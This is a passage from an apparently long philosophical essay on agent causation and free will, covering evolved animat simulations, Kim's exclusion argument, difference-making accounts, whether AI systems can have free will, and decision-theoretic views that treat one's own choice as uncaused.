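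In another model, LuValle and colleagues compared two controllers. The first senses a random challenge, which is 0 or 1, passes the signal along an internal channel and acts. It succeeds if the outcome matches the challenge. Its sensor, channel and actuator make errors 10, 5 and 10 per cent of the time. The second is identical except that it reverses every action. The same amounts of information flow through both, and the inward and outward flows are equal, but the first succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time and the second 21.2 per cent.

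A system can therefore regulate something well without influencing its environment more than the environment influences it. This counts against the idea that agents are the dominant cause in their interactions with their environment, but not against Barandiaran and colleagues, who had already rejected dominance in favour of modulation. The twin supports their separate requirement that an agent act according to norms, because the flow of information does not show which controller is regulating correctly.

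### Tracing the causes of a simulated agent's movements

In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) asked how much an agent's movements are caused by internal factors, such as memory, and how much by what it senses. They expected internal causes to matter more in agents whose tasks were hard relative to what the agents could sense.

Each simulated agent, called an animat, is at the bottom of a grid 16 units wide and 35 high. Blocks fall diagonally, one per trial, and the animat moves left or right to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The animat is three units wide, with a sensor at each end and a gap between them. A sensor switches on when a block is directly above it.

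Each animat has a network of at most eight nodes, each either on or off. Two are sensors, two are motors, and up to four are hidden nodes, which can store information. The animat goes right if only its second motor is on, goes left if only its first is on, and otherwise stays put. The motors do not feed back into the rest of the network.

The researchers evolved the animats' wiring through mutation and selection instead of designing it. In each of three conditions, they evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations, with selection favouring animats that caught and avoided the right blocks.

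| Condition | Sensors | Catch blocks of size | Avoid blocks of size | Reached 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

All the animats need some memory, because a single glimpse of a block does not show which way it is moving. Those with one sensor or the hard task need more, since they have to combine information from several moments to tell block sizes apart. The main analysis of the one-sensor condition used only the 11 successful cases.

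#### How the causes are computed

To find what caused a motor to be on or off, Juel and colleagues considered every set of sensors and hidden nodes at the previous step. For each set, they asked how much more probable its actual state becomes once we know the state of the motor. If x is the earlier state of the set and y the state of the motor, the causal strength is:

α = log₂ [ p(x | y) / p(x) ]

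The set with the greatest strength is the cause. Albantakis explains in *A quantitative account of agents and their actions* that these probabilities come from interventions that put the nodes into every possible state, not from watching the animat play. The two motors together can also have their own cause if their joint state gives information about the earlier nodes that neither motor gives separately.

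In one example, an animat moves right at step 15. Its first motor is off because the second sensor and hidden node D were both on a step earlier. This causal link has a strength of 1.415 bits, which means that the motor being off makes that earlier combination about 2.7 times as probable as it would otherwise be. The second motor is on because the second sensor was on while hidden nodes B and C were off, and this link has a strength of 0.415 bits. The same three nodes also cause the motors' joint state, which adds another 0.415 bits.

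A node can be part of a cause by being off, and a node connected to a motor is not always part of the cause. The first sensor connects to both motors but contributes nothing to the animat's movement at step 15. The sensor does contribute when the animat makes the same movement at step 32.

The researchers divided the strength of each cause equally among its nodes to work out how much was internal and how much was external. The cause of the first motor's state contains one sensor and one hidden node, so each gets half of the 1.415 bits. Each of the other two causes contains one sensor and two hidden nodes. In total, the hidden nodes get about 1.26 bits and the sensor gets 0.98, so a little over half of the strength of this movement's direct causes was internal.

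The researchers then traced the causes back in time. They took all the nodes that had helped cause the movement, looked one step earlier for the causes of those nodes' states, and repeated this for up to 15 steps, stopping sooner if only sensors were left.

#### What they found

Animats with one sensor relied more on internal causes than the other two groups did. Their hidden nodes had more causal strength, their sensor had less, and the internal share of causal strength was higher.

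The hard task did not have this effect on direct causes. Animats that evolved on it had less internal causal strength than those in the baseline condition, and about the same internal share. More nodes helped cause each movement, which Juel and colleagues attribute to the need to respond to more kinds of block with the same few movements. So the direct causes matched what they expected in one of the two difficult conditions.

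The two difficult conditions gave more similar results when the causes were traced further back. In both, internal and sensory causes were each stronger in total than in the baseline condition, and the causal chains were longer and more varied. But internal causes still made up a larger share of the total only in the animats with one sensor.

The density of connections to the motors hardly differed between the conditions, so counting those connections would not have revealed most of this. But the way the researchers divide up causal strength probably explains part of the one-sensor result. Two of the six nodes that can cause a movement in a baseline animat are sensors, compared with one of five in a one-sensor animat. If every node took part equally often, the sensors' share would fall from a third to a fifth even if the animat used its memory in the same way.

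### How far back the measure reaches

Albantakis, who also worked on the animat study, uses the same method to separate reflexes from autonomous actions. Two animats may both move right, but the movement is a reflex if it was caused by a sensor that has just switched on, and an autonomous action if it was caused by the state of the animat's hidden nodes. This is a reasonable way to distinguish a knee jerk from a vote, and it does not depend on whether anyone is ultimately responsible for their actions.

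Juel and colleagues' method cannot show that an action ultimately originates in the agent. A hidden node counts as an internal cause even if it is on only because a sensor switched on several steps earlier. Tracing the causes back reveals only 15 steps of this history, and Juel and colleagues leave open whether the causes of a movement's causes are also causes of the movement. The method also treats the network's wiring as given. An animat's wiring largely determines what it does in each situation, much as Ruth's character does in the Basic Argument, and the animat did not choose this wiring, which came from mutation and selection.

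Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, asks whether memories of the environment should count towards an agent's autonomy at all. One measure she describes, adapted from a proposal by Bertschinger and colleagues, leaves out whatever the recent environment already accounts for. For a network with no randomness, it comes to:

A = H(hidden and motor states now | the last m states of the sensors)

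H is entropy, which here measures in bits how uncertain the network's present state is to someone who knows what its sensors registered over the last m steps. Suppose a hidden node only stores what a sensor registered three steps ago. If m is 1, the node's state may be quite uncertain, and that uncertainty adds to the animat's autonomy. If m is 3, the node's state can be read from the sensor record, so it adds nothing.

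Lengthening the record can reduce this uncertainty but never increase it. Any uncertainty that remains must come from the network's state when the record began, because there is no randomness and the wiring is fixed. If the record goes back to the start of the animat's existence, the only remaining source is its starting state, which it did not choose either. If Ruth's brain worked like such a network, her vote would score high on a record of the last minute, because it depended on a leaflet she had read weeks before, but it might score almost nothing on a record of her whole life.

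## Whether the whole agent is a cause over and above its parts

Arguments about origination trace a vote back to earlier causes, such as leaflets and upbringings. Another challenge comes from smaller-scale causes at work during the action itself. While Ruth intends to raise her arm, neurons are firing in her brain, and their firing seems to be enough to make her muscles contract. It is then hard to see what her intention, or Ruth herself, contributes. In *My brain made me do it*, the philosophers List and Menzies (2017) sum up the popular version of this challenge in a slogan: "My brain made me do it, therefore I couldn't have been free".

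### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave the argument its best-known form, which relies on supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot change without a change in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* uses the example of a Mona Lisa printed on a dot-matrix printer. The picture can't change unless some of the dots do, though a dot or two could change without altering the picture. Many philosophers think Ruth's mental states supervene on her brain state in this way.

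Four claims then come into conflict, although each is plausible on its own:

1. *Mental causation.* Some events have mental causes. Ruth's arm rises because she intends to raise it.
2. *Physical completeness.* Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Some pattern of firing in Ruth's brain is enough to make her arm rise.
3. *Irreducibility.* The mental cause is distinct from the physical one.
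4. *Exclusion.* No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, except in cases of genuine overdetermination.

An effect is overdetermined when two independent processes lead to it, as when someone drops a lit match in a house at the moment lightning strikes it. Ruth's intention and her neurons are not independent, because the intention depends on the neurons. The words "at a given time" allow for causal chains, in which an earlier and a later event can both be sufficient. Kim takes the fourth claim to mean that a sufficient physical cause excludes any other cause at that time, because if it excluded only a second *sufficient* cause, Ruth's intention could still be a partial cause.

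People have good reasons for accepting the second and third claims. Conservation of energy seems to rule out nonphysical influences on physical events, and neuroscientists keep finding neural causes of behaviour. As for irreducibility, a human and a shark can both be hungry for fish although their brains work differently, so hunger can't be identical with one kind of human brain activity.

Epiphenomenalists reject the first claim and hold that mental states accompany brain activity without causing anything. Dualists who think a non-physical mind acts on the body reject the second. Reductionists reject the third and say that Ruth's intention simply is the firing of her neurons.

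The argument threatens both sides in the dispute over whether Ruth or her mental states cause her actions. If her neurons exclude her intention as a cause, they exclude the cause that the standard causal theory relies on. They also exclude Ruth herself if she is distinct from her neurons.

### What the arm's rising depends on

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject the fourth claim. They think it confuses being sufficient for an effect with causing it. A cause, on their view, makes a difference to its effect, and F makes a difference to G if and only if:

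- if F were present, G would be present; and
- if F were absent, G would be absent.

We check both conditions by looking at situations relevantly similar to the actual one. The first condition requires that the effect would still occur if the circumstances were slightly different. The second is Hume's test.

Suppose that at noon Ruth's brain can be in any of three states:

| Brain state | Does she intend to raise her arm? | What her arm does |
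|---|---|---|
| B₁ | Yes | Rises |
| B₂ | Yes | Rises |
| B₀ | No | Stays down |

B₁ and B₂ are two ways for her brain to realise the same intention, perhaps differing in when a few neurons fire. Suppose she is in B₁ but would otherwise have been in B₂.

B₁ meets the first condition, since her arm rises whenever B₁ occurs. But it fails the second, because without B₁ there would have been B₂ and her arm would have risen anyway. Her intention meets both conditions, since her arm rises if she has it, whether as B₁ or B₂, and stays down if she doesn't. So it is the intention that makes the difference, rather than B₁. List and Menzies call this "downwards exclusion", because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim expected.

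Physical completeness still holds, because B₁ is sufficient for the movement, but B₁ is too specific to be the cause. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would have pecked at a scarlet target too, so the cause was that the target was red.

Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Very different sequences of spikes can produce the same average, so many different sequences can underlie a monkey's intention to reach for a particular piece of fruit.

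### When the result fails

List and Menzies prove that whether the higher level is the cause rather than the lower level depends on the system, and the toy case shows how.

Suppose B₂ is a feebler version of the intention and would not have raised Ruth's arm. B₁ now meets both conditions, because her arm would have stayed down without B₁. Whether the intention also makes a difference depends on how easily B₂ could have happened instead. If it easily could have, then Ruth could easily have had the intention without her arm going up, so the intention fails the first condition and Kim is right about this case. If B₂ was a remote possibility, the intention meets both conditions, and both it and B₁ are causes.

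Or suppose that B₂ would have raised her arm, but Ruth was wavering, so without B₁ she would have formed no intention. Then the alternative to B₁ is B₀, in which her arm stays down. So again both B₁ and the intention make a difference.

The original result therefore depends on B₂ being the nearest alternative to B₁. List and Menzies defend this assumption by appealing to how people judge causal claims. We expect a cause to keep having its effect when unimportant details change, and in psychology the exact behaviour of single neurons usually counts as an unimportant detail. That seems true, but it makes the exclusion of B₁ depend on our standards for causal claims as well as on Ruth's brain. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with them that Kim relies on a slanted conception of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on whether an effect is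 sensitive to the way a mental state is realised.

Even where the result holds, it rules out only the exact neural pattern as what makes the difference, not everything neural. The broader neural condition of being in either B₁ or B₂ passes the test exactly as the intention does. In the monkeys, the average firing rate is a natural candidate for such a condition. A reductionist could therefore say that the monkey's intention just is the average firing rate, and List and Menzies allow that some mental properties may turn out to be neural properties.

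Kim instead replies that by causation he means "generation, or effective production", which is stronger than one thing's depending on another. In this sense B₁ produced the movement, because its spikes travelled down the nerves to the muscles, and B₂ never happened. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means being sufficient, it isn't causation. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but the pill isn't the cause.

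The pill is a good counterexample to treating sufficiency as causation, but Kim need not equate the two. He could say that a physical process connects the spikes to the arm, and that no such process connects the pill to the man's not being pregnant. The disagreement is then about whether physical connection or dependence is the relation that matters. If we want to know which of Ruth's states her vote depended on, her intention is a good answer, and the standard causal theory can still count it as a cause. But this reply doesn't show that the intention adds any causal influence beyond what the neurons supply.

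### Causal control in people and machines

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds an account of free will on difference-making and applies it to machines. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency.* It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It has more than one course of action to choose from.
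- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and similar states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

His example of causal control is raising his own arm to vote "yes" in a committee. For a machine, the question is whether its representations and goals ever explain its behavior better than its low-level algorithm does. Suppose a self-driving car stops at a junction. If it would have stopped in any of the many electronic states that represent a pedestrian ahead, and would have driven on if it had been in none of them, then its representation of the pedestrian made the difference. The car's circuits are no more an objection to this than Ruth's neurons are in her case.

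List treats the second condition in a similar way. The full state of a computer may leave only one possible next step, but a description of its beliefs and goals is coarser and may leave several open. He thinks possibility at this coarser level is what matters for choice.

A thermostat seems to have causal control too. Many different arrangements of its molecules could register that the room is too cold, and all of them would turn the heating on. List does not want thermostats or chess computers to have free will, so he adds that we should attribute it only when treating the system as making choices is clearly the better explanation. We can describe a chess computer completely as a rule that takes each position to the next one, whereas for people, and perhaps for some AI systems, there may be no practical alternative to talking about choices.

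But what is practical depends on who is explaining. A much faster investigator might predict Ruth from her neurons alone, though Ruth herself would be no different. List answers that a successful explanation is *evidence* of agency, not what agency consists in, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. This is reasonable, but his three conditions must then describe a real difference between Ruth and the thermostat. Causal control does not, so at least one of the other two conditions must.

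List does not require consciousness. A system that experienced nothing could meet all three conditions.

### Why some theorists deny that computers cause anything

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) treat consciousness as essential and reach a very different conclusion about computers. They start from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness which holds that to exist physically is to be able to have effects and be affected. In this theory, a quantity called φ measures how much causal power a set of units loses when it is divided at its weakest point. Among overlapping sets, the theory holds, only the one with the highest φ exists "for itself", and an experience is identical to the causal structure of such a set. Anything else, including a rock or a human body, exists only relative to an observer.

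Applied to Ruth, the argument is:

1. When she consciously decides to vote, her experience is the causal structure of one set of units, probably towards the back of her cerebral cortex.
2. The same units cannot also support smaller entities, so her neurons do not exist as things in their own right.
3. Only what exists in its own right can properly cause anything.
4. So she causes her arm to rise, and her neurons do not.

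Like Kim, Tononi and colleagues think that causes at one level exclude causes at the other, but they hold that the whole is the cause and the neurons are not. If a burst of activity in Ruth's spinal cord threw her arm up while she was in a dreamless sleep, Ruth as a whole would not be the cause.

To show what this implies for computers, they compare a system of four logic gates with a computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The two behave identically. The small system has a φ above zero and forms a single entity. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Parts of it, such as its clock and memory registers, score above zero, but their causal structure would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Tononi and colleagues conclude that the computer does not exist as one thing, and therefore cannot cause anything. Size makes no difference, so a computer that simulated Ruth's whole brain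 would not cause anything either. List's conditions would give the same verdict on Ruth and the simulation, because the same beliefs and goals would have the same effects in both. (Tononi and colleagues leave aside quantum computers and computers whose hardware fully copies the organisation of neurons.)

Tononi and colleagues also deny that a rock properly causes the damage when it rolls down a hill into an empty car, though they accept that it is a cause relative to an observer. Computers fail to be causes only in this sense, so the claim about them is less startling than it sounds. The argument depends on its third step, and someone who thinks that rocks exist whether or not anyone is conscious has no reason to accept that step. Tononi and colleagues cite evidence that interactions within the cortex break down in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. This evidence supports the theory's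 account of when people are conscious, but it doesn't bear on whether unconscious things are causes.

The theory also does not supply the cause that defenders of agent causation want, a persisting person. On this theory, Ruth's experience at that moment causes her arm to rise. Her body is not part of that cause, and Tononi and colleagues say that nobody is there during dreamless sleep.

### Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria

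In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) try to show that a whole living organism can have causal power that does not reduce to the power of its parts, without breaking any physical law. They see three threats to this idea: that the smallest physical constituents do all the causing, that some component such as a belief or a neural circuit does, or that the environment does. They propose eight criteria that together are meant to answer all three.

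| Criterion | What it requires of a system |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, such as a cell membrane, and work to stay out of equilibrium with the surroundings |
| Persistence | Lasting through time, which organisms do by constantly rebuilding their own organisation |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that starts inside and does not wait for a stimulus |
| Holistic integration | Parts that depend on one another too much to work in isolation |
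| Low-level indeterminacy | A microscopic state that does not fix the next one |
| Multiple realisability | Patterns that have the same effect whatever their microscopic details |
| Historicity | States that have a meaning because of past evolution and learning |
| Agent-level normativity | Things that are good or bad for the whole system, not for its parts |

Potter and Mitchell regard each criterion as necessary and as a matter of degree, and think that living things may meet all of them.

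Their main example of integration is a bacterium swimming towards food. A receptor detects the food and sends a signal that controls the bacterium's tail, but the cell's metabolic state changes how the bacterium responds to the same chemical. That is a good reason not to single out the pathway from receptor to tail as the cause of the swimming. It shows that more of the parts matter than biologists might have supposed, but not that the whole does anything beyond what all the parts do together.

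Potter and Mitchell compare organisms to what Stuart Kauffman calls a "Kantian whole", whose parts exist by means of one another. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* reports that Kant described a natural purpose, such as an organism, as "both cause and effect of itself". He was referring to reproduction, growth and the way an organism's parts maintain one another. In these processes, earlier stages cause later ones and some parts sustain others, as in Lewis's howling loudspeaker, so nothing strictly causes itself.

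Three of the criteria are meant to answer Kim. The first is indeterminacy. Quantum physics gives only probabilities for what a system will do next, and Potter and Mitchell think this leaves room for causes at a higher level. But Kim's second claim can be restated to say that physical conditions fix the *probability* of every physical event, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the choice between the two versions makes no substantive difference. If Ruth's intention altered those probabilities, the ones physics gives would be wrong. If it doesn't alter them, it makes no use of the indeterminacy.

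Multiple realisability provides a better argument. Many neurons fire if enough signals reach them within a short period, regardless of exactly when each signal arrives. Different patterns of input therefore have the same effect, and the effect depends on the broader pattern. This is List and Menzies's argument with a biological mechanism added. It doesn't need indeterminacy, since nothing in the case of B₁ and B₂ was random.

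Potter and Mitchell also appeal to historicity, the role of the past in what an organism does now. A chemical on the receptor triggers the bacterium's swimming, but the bacterium responds to that chemical as it does because its ancestors survived by doing so. Potter and Mitchell argue that a description of the bacterium at one instant leaves this history out. They are right, and the history is part of any full explanation, but evolution affects what the bacterium does now only through the structure it has left behind. If an exact physical copy came together by accident, it would swim in the same way. Potter and Mitchell could reply that the copy would have no reason to swim towards food, but then having a reason would make no difference to how the bacterium swims.

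Potter and Mitchell's last criterion is meant to answer people who say that beliefs and intentions are what cause actions. They reply that only an agent can have an intention, and that its having the intention is what matters causally. They say that when we take all of a creature's psychological states together, integrated and with their history, this "just is agent causation". But Ruth's having an intention at noon is an event, and defenders of the standard theory already say that such events cause her arm to rise. Potter and Mitchell have given a good account of which events count as the organism's doing something, but they have not identified a power that does not reduce to events, which is what they set out to find.

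### A model with two sets of laws

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, also think that holistic integration cannot give the whole any power beyond that of its interacting parts. They try to build a mechanism that would give it such power. They think part of the difficulty is that nobody can intervene on a supervening state alone. A hypnotist who gives Ruth an intention must also change her brain, and so can't tell whether the intention itself affects it. They therefore look for something at the upper level that can change while the lower level stays the same, and that affects the lower level afterwards.

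Their model has six steps. The notation here is slightly simpler than theirs.

1. *Supervenience.* The lower level, or base, consists of physical quantities x, such as the strengths of connections between neurons. An upper-level item X is a function that a network computes, and the base fixes it: X = f(x).
2. *Why supervenience is not enough.* Suppose the next state of the base depends on both levels, so that x_next = p(x, X). Since X is f(x), we can write this as x_next = p(x, f(x)), which mentions only x. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is an epiphenomenon, with no effect of its own.
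3. *The index sequence.* Now take two functions, X and Y, and number them 1 and 2. The sequence [1, 2] stands for XY, which means applying Y and then X. The sequence [2, 1] stands for YX. A pair of sequences gives an equation, here XY = YX.
4. *The error.* For a given input, the two sides of the equation may come out different. The difference is the feedback error.
5. *The feedback.* The base changes so as to reduce the error.
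6. *The second law.* The pair of sequences, c, changes according to a law of its own, c_next = P(c, w), where w stands for other conditions.

This example shows how the sequence affects the base. Let X multiply its input by 2 and let Y add y to it, where y is a quantity in the base that starts at 3. For an input of 1, XY gives (1 + 3) × 2 = 8 and YX gives (1 × 2) + 3 = 5, so the error is 3. The feedback lowers y to 0, which removes the error. Then the second law replaces the pair with [1] and [2], which stand for the equation X = Y. X still turns 1 into 2, but Y now leaves 1 unchanged, so the feedback raises y to 1 to remove the new error. The change in the sequence caused this second adjustment, and nothing about y itself prompted it.

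Ohmura and colleagues say that the second law plays the role of "I". In Ruth's case, it would change discrete states such as her beliefs and desires, and they regard this change as agent causation. The feedback would then move her body to satisfy the new desire, and they regard this movement as caused by mental events. They see the result as a version of Clarke's 1993 theory, in which both the agent and her mental states are causes.

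### Whether a physical sequence can escape supervenience

The model works only if the sequence does not itself supervene on the base, because the substitution in the second step would otherwise eliminate it too. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025), which describes the same mechanism, says that the choice and order of the indexes "are not determined by the underlying supervenience relations". This is correct about the function f, which specifies only which X goes with which x, not which sequence is in force.

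But a brain or a computer has to store the sequence in some physical state, m. If the sequence can't change without some change in m, it supervenes on m, and we can write c = g(m). The second law then describes more coarsely how m changes. The present state of x, m and the remaining physical conditions together fixes their next state, so we can leave the sequence out of the description, just as we could leave out X.

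Ohmura and colleagues avoid this result by defining the base as a particular set of quantities, the x's, and placing the sequence outside it. So the sequence is independent of those quantities, but not of everything physical. They could hardly claim more, since they also say that a physical system can implement the model without violating any physical law. This leaves them with two options:

- If the base includes the store, the sequence supervenes on the base, and by their own second step it is an epiphenomenon.
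- If the base leaves the store out, the sequence can affect the base. But then one physical part of the system is acting on another, and the whole has no special role.

A heating system shows how little the second option requires. Suppose it keeps the hall as warm as the kitchen during the day and as warm as the bedroom at night. The average temperature of each room supervenes on the motion of its air molecules. A timer sets which two temperatures have to match, and the heaters reduce the difference between them. The timer's setting can change before the air does, and the new setting then affects the air. The system has all the elements of the model, but nobody would say that the timer's setting is a cause over and above its circuits.

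Ohmura and colleagues accuse Kim of confusing the claim that physical events have sufficient physical causes with the claim that events at one level have sufficient causes at that level. The claims do differ. If a timer turns on the heating in a house, for example, someone who studied only the air would never find out why it warmed up when it did. But Kim's argument needs only the first claim, which the example doesn't contradict, because the timer's circuits are as physical as the air.

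*Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback control* (2026) develops the model further and adds that the power of the upper level is not the power of consciousness. It assumes that neural activity correlated with conscious experience influences the mechanism for "I", which then influences the rest of the system. On this account the "I" has ordinary neural causes, whereas Tononi and colleagues hold that the experience itself is the cause.

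A simpler repair is to give up the second step. The substitution shows that we can describe what the base does without mentioning the upper level. We can also describe what Ruth's arm does by listing B₁, B₂ and B₀ without mentioning her intention, but her intention still made the difference. The same is true of the sequence. Many states of the store could hold the pair [1] and [2], and with any of them y would have moved to 1, whereas with the old pair it would have stayed at 0. So the sequence can be a cause even though it supervenes on the store. But the timer's setting is a cause in the same sense, so this kind of causation can't be what makes a system an agent.

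## Decision models that treat one's own choice as uncaused

Neuroscientists, and philosophers such as Kim, ask what caused Ruth's vote. While the chair is reading the motion, though, Ruth has to decide how to vote. Decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose well, is about that decision, and most of its models treat her choice as uncaused.

The computer scientist Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives the usual rule. Each possible outcome y has a utility U(y), which measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option x is then:

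EU(x) = Σ Pₓ(y) × U(y)

The sum covers all the outcomes, and Pₓ(y) is the probability that y would happen if the agent did x. The agent should choose the option with the highest total. The formula includes probabilities for the outcomes but not the probability that the agent will choose x.

### Spohn's two principles

Spohn (2007), in *The Core of Free Will*, defends two principles about such models:

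- *No probabilities for acts.* A decision model must not contain the agent's own probabilities for the options she is deciding between.
- *Acts are exogenous.* Those options have no causes within the model.

In support of the first, Spohn describes what people do when they deliberate. Ruth considers what the motion would achieve, how much she cares about it and how the other members will probably vote. She does not consider how likely she is to vote for it herself, which is a question for an onlooker.

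Spohn thinks that the second principle follows from the first. Once Ruth starts to think about what might cause her to vote for the motion, she is beginning to estimate how likely she is to do it, and has stopped deliberating. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, puts the argument more formally:

1. If a causal graph agrees with a person's probabilities, a variable in it can have causes only if the person has probabilities for that variable given those causes.
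2. A decision model contains no probabilities for the options, conditional or otherwise.
3. So nothing in the model can be a cause of the choice.

The first step relies on Spohn's theory of causation, which defines direct causal dependence by patterns of conditional probability within a chosen set of variables. Someone with a different theory could reject this step, because Ruth might be sure that a leaflet is among the causes of her vote without having any idea how likely the vote is. Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion applies only to the model. Ruth's choice may still have causes outside the model, just as her desire had causes outside the original graph of the vote.

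Spohn argues for a stronger conclusion, that "in the subject's normative perspective, his own actions are uncaused". This is the perspective of someone asking what to do. An observer may correctly regard the same action as fully determined by earlier events. Spohn compares this with Kant's view that freedom belongs to one world and determinism to another. He finds Kant's two worlds absurd, but thinks that two perspectives on one world can also accommodate both freedom and determinism, and that this is the core of free will.

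#### From the observer's graph to the deliberator's

The two perspectives are related in a precise way. Suppose a leaflet may have gone round the village before the meeting. L is whether it did, V is whether Ruth votes for the motion, O is how the other members vote, and M is whether the motion passes. The leaflet affects everyone's votes, and the votes determine the result, so the arrows are L → V, L → O, V → M and O → M. An observer's probabilities break up into one factor for each variable:

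P(l, v, o, m) = P(l) × P(v | l) × P(o | l) × P(m | v, o)

To get from this to Ruth's decision model, we delete the arrow from L to V and the factor that goes with it:

Pᵥ(l, o, m) = P(l) × P(o | l) × P(m | v, o)

This is the same as intervening on V. Every other causal relation stays the same, so the two perspectives differ only about what leads to Ruth's choice.

The deletion makes a practical difference. An observer who sees Ruth vote for the motion has some evidence that the leaflet went round, and therefore that other members will vote for it too. But Ruth would be foolish to vote for the motion in order to make it more likely that the leaflet had gone round. In *Causality* (2000), Pearl distinguishes acts from actions. An act is what we see from outside, and we can treat it as evidence of its causes. An action is an option that someone is weighing, and it is not evidence of anything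 that came before it. Once Ruth has voted, her action has become an act, and even she can treat it as evidence. Pearl points out that people who ignored this difference would avoid the doctor to reduce the probability that they were seriously ill.

#### Whether the perspectives are on a par

Spohn grants that the observer's graph fills in what the deliberator's leaves out, but he denies that this makes the observer's perspective primary. He imagines Laplace's demon, a being who knows the state of every particle and all the laws of physics. The demon could not tell whether Ruth will be happy tomorrow unless it had the concept of happiness. Spohn argues that it would have to be able to ask normative questions itself to understand her deliberation.

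That may well be true, but it shows only that an observer has to understand Ruth's reasoning, not that the observer has to accept that nothing caused her vote. If the deliberator's graph is the observer's graph with some arrows removed, it is more natural to say that Ruth's model omits the causes of her choice than that her choice is uncaused from her standpoint. She can believe in the leaflet's influence the whole time without using that belief to compare her options.

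### Schwarz's puzzle about uncaused interventions

Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, starts from the same practice but finds it puzzling. In his example, Jack needs to get to town and could take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine with a driver for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, which he isn't. We don't advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich, or advise him against it on the grounds that he would have to have a brain tumour to do something so silly. We consider what would follow from each option and ignore what might have led to it, as if Jack could reach into the world from outside. But his choice has causes, and no one can perform an uncaused intervention.

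Jocasta's case makes the puzzle sharper. She believes that the world obeys certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and since she wants to tell the truth, she says yes. This seems to be the right answer, so "no" should have been worse. But given the laws and the past, she had to say yes. If we imagine her saying no, we have to change one or the other:

- Suppose we change the laws. Then the world does not obey the laws she believes in, and "no" would have been true.
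- Suppose we keep the laws and change the past. Then the same problem arises if the question was about a past event that would have been different.

We would like to hold both fixed and vary only her answer, but the laws make this impossible.

#### The robot's motor commands

Schwarz's solution starts with how to design a robot. Its processor controls its limbs through wires, and a current in the red wire normally raises its left arm. We could program the robot to activate the red wire whenever raising the arm would serve its goals. That would go wrong if the robot were standing against a wall, because the same current would make the arm push against it. So we give the robot a list of basic options, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which Schwarz calls motor commands. Choosing X₂ activates the red wire, but "X₂" doesn't mean "raise the left arm" or "activate the red wire". The robot's database records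 what tends to happen after X₂ in various circumstances, which the robot can learn by trial and error.

The database has no entry for what leads to X₂. If it did, the robot might choose X₂ because it preferred the past that usually goes with X₂, even though it can't influence the past. Its commands therefore appear to it to be uncaused. Schwarz suspects that people evolved to work in roughly the same way. Neither the robot's choices nor ours are uncaused, but he thinks the idea that they are may be a fiction we can't do without. An accurate description of Ruth's options as electrochemical events in her brain wouldn't help her decide how to vote.

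This explains, without supposing that any choice is uncaused, why a well-designed agent would ignore the causes of its choices. The word "fiction" may be too strong, because a database with no entry for the causes of X₂ contains nothing false about them. The robot has a problem only if it also believes that the laws and the past allow it just one command, and still compares several commands while holding the laws and the past fixed. Jocasta has this problem because the question is about the very thing that would have to change for her to answer differently. Jack avoids it because the limousine would bankrupt him however he came to hire it, so he loses nothing by ignoring the causes of his choice.

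### Ismael on evidence about one's own decision

*Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation* (Ismael 2007) explains the special status of one's own choices in terms of evidence. If Ruth wants to sketch the village hall accurately, the hall constrains what she draws. Nothing constrains her in this way when she says "I promise to come", because saying it makes it true that she has promised. Ismael thinks decisions are like promises. Suppose Ruth asks herself whether she will decide to vote for a motion or against it. Whichever answer she gives will be correct. No evidence she already has could prove it wrong, because deciding creates stronger evidence than any she had before. Wanting to answer correctly therefore gives her no guidance, and she has to ask what she *should* do.

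This peculiarity applies only to Ruth, and only while she is deciding. Her friends can be wrong about what she will decide, and she can be wrong about what she decided last week. Ismael relates this to a remark by Elizabeth Anscombe. "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, which the speaker would support with evidence, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention, which the speaker would support with reasons for walking.

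Ismael concludes that, to the person deciding, a decision is a free variable, "lifted out of the causal order". She accepts that this is an effect of perspective, and quotes Pearl's observation that a model of the entire universe would have no interventions, because nothing would be left outside it to intervene. In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes also ties causation to deliberation, taking causal relations to correspond to the evidential relations people need when they decide on one thing in order to achieve another.

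Ismael's argument applies most clearly to the decision itself. As she says, deciding to raise an arm is a reliable way of getting it raised, but deciding to make a delicious mushroom risotto is less reliable. The argument shows only that evidence can't *settle* what Ruth will decide in a way that leaves her no room to decide otherwise. She can still have plenty of evidence about her decision. If she has voted for library funding at twenty meetings in a row, she has good reason to expect to do so again.

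### A prize in one of two boxes

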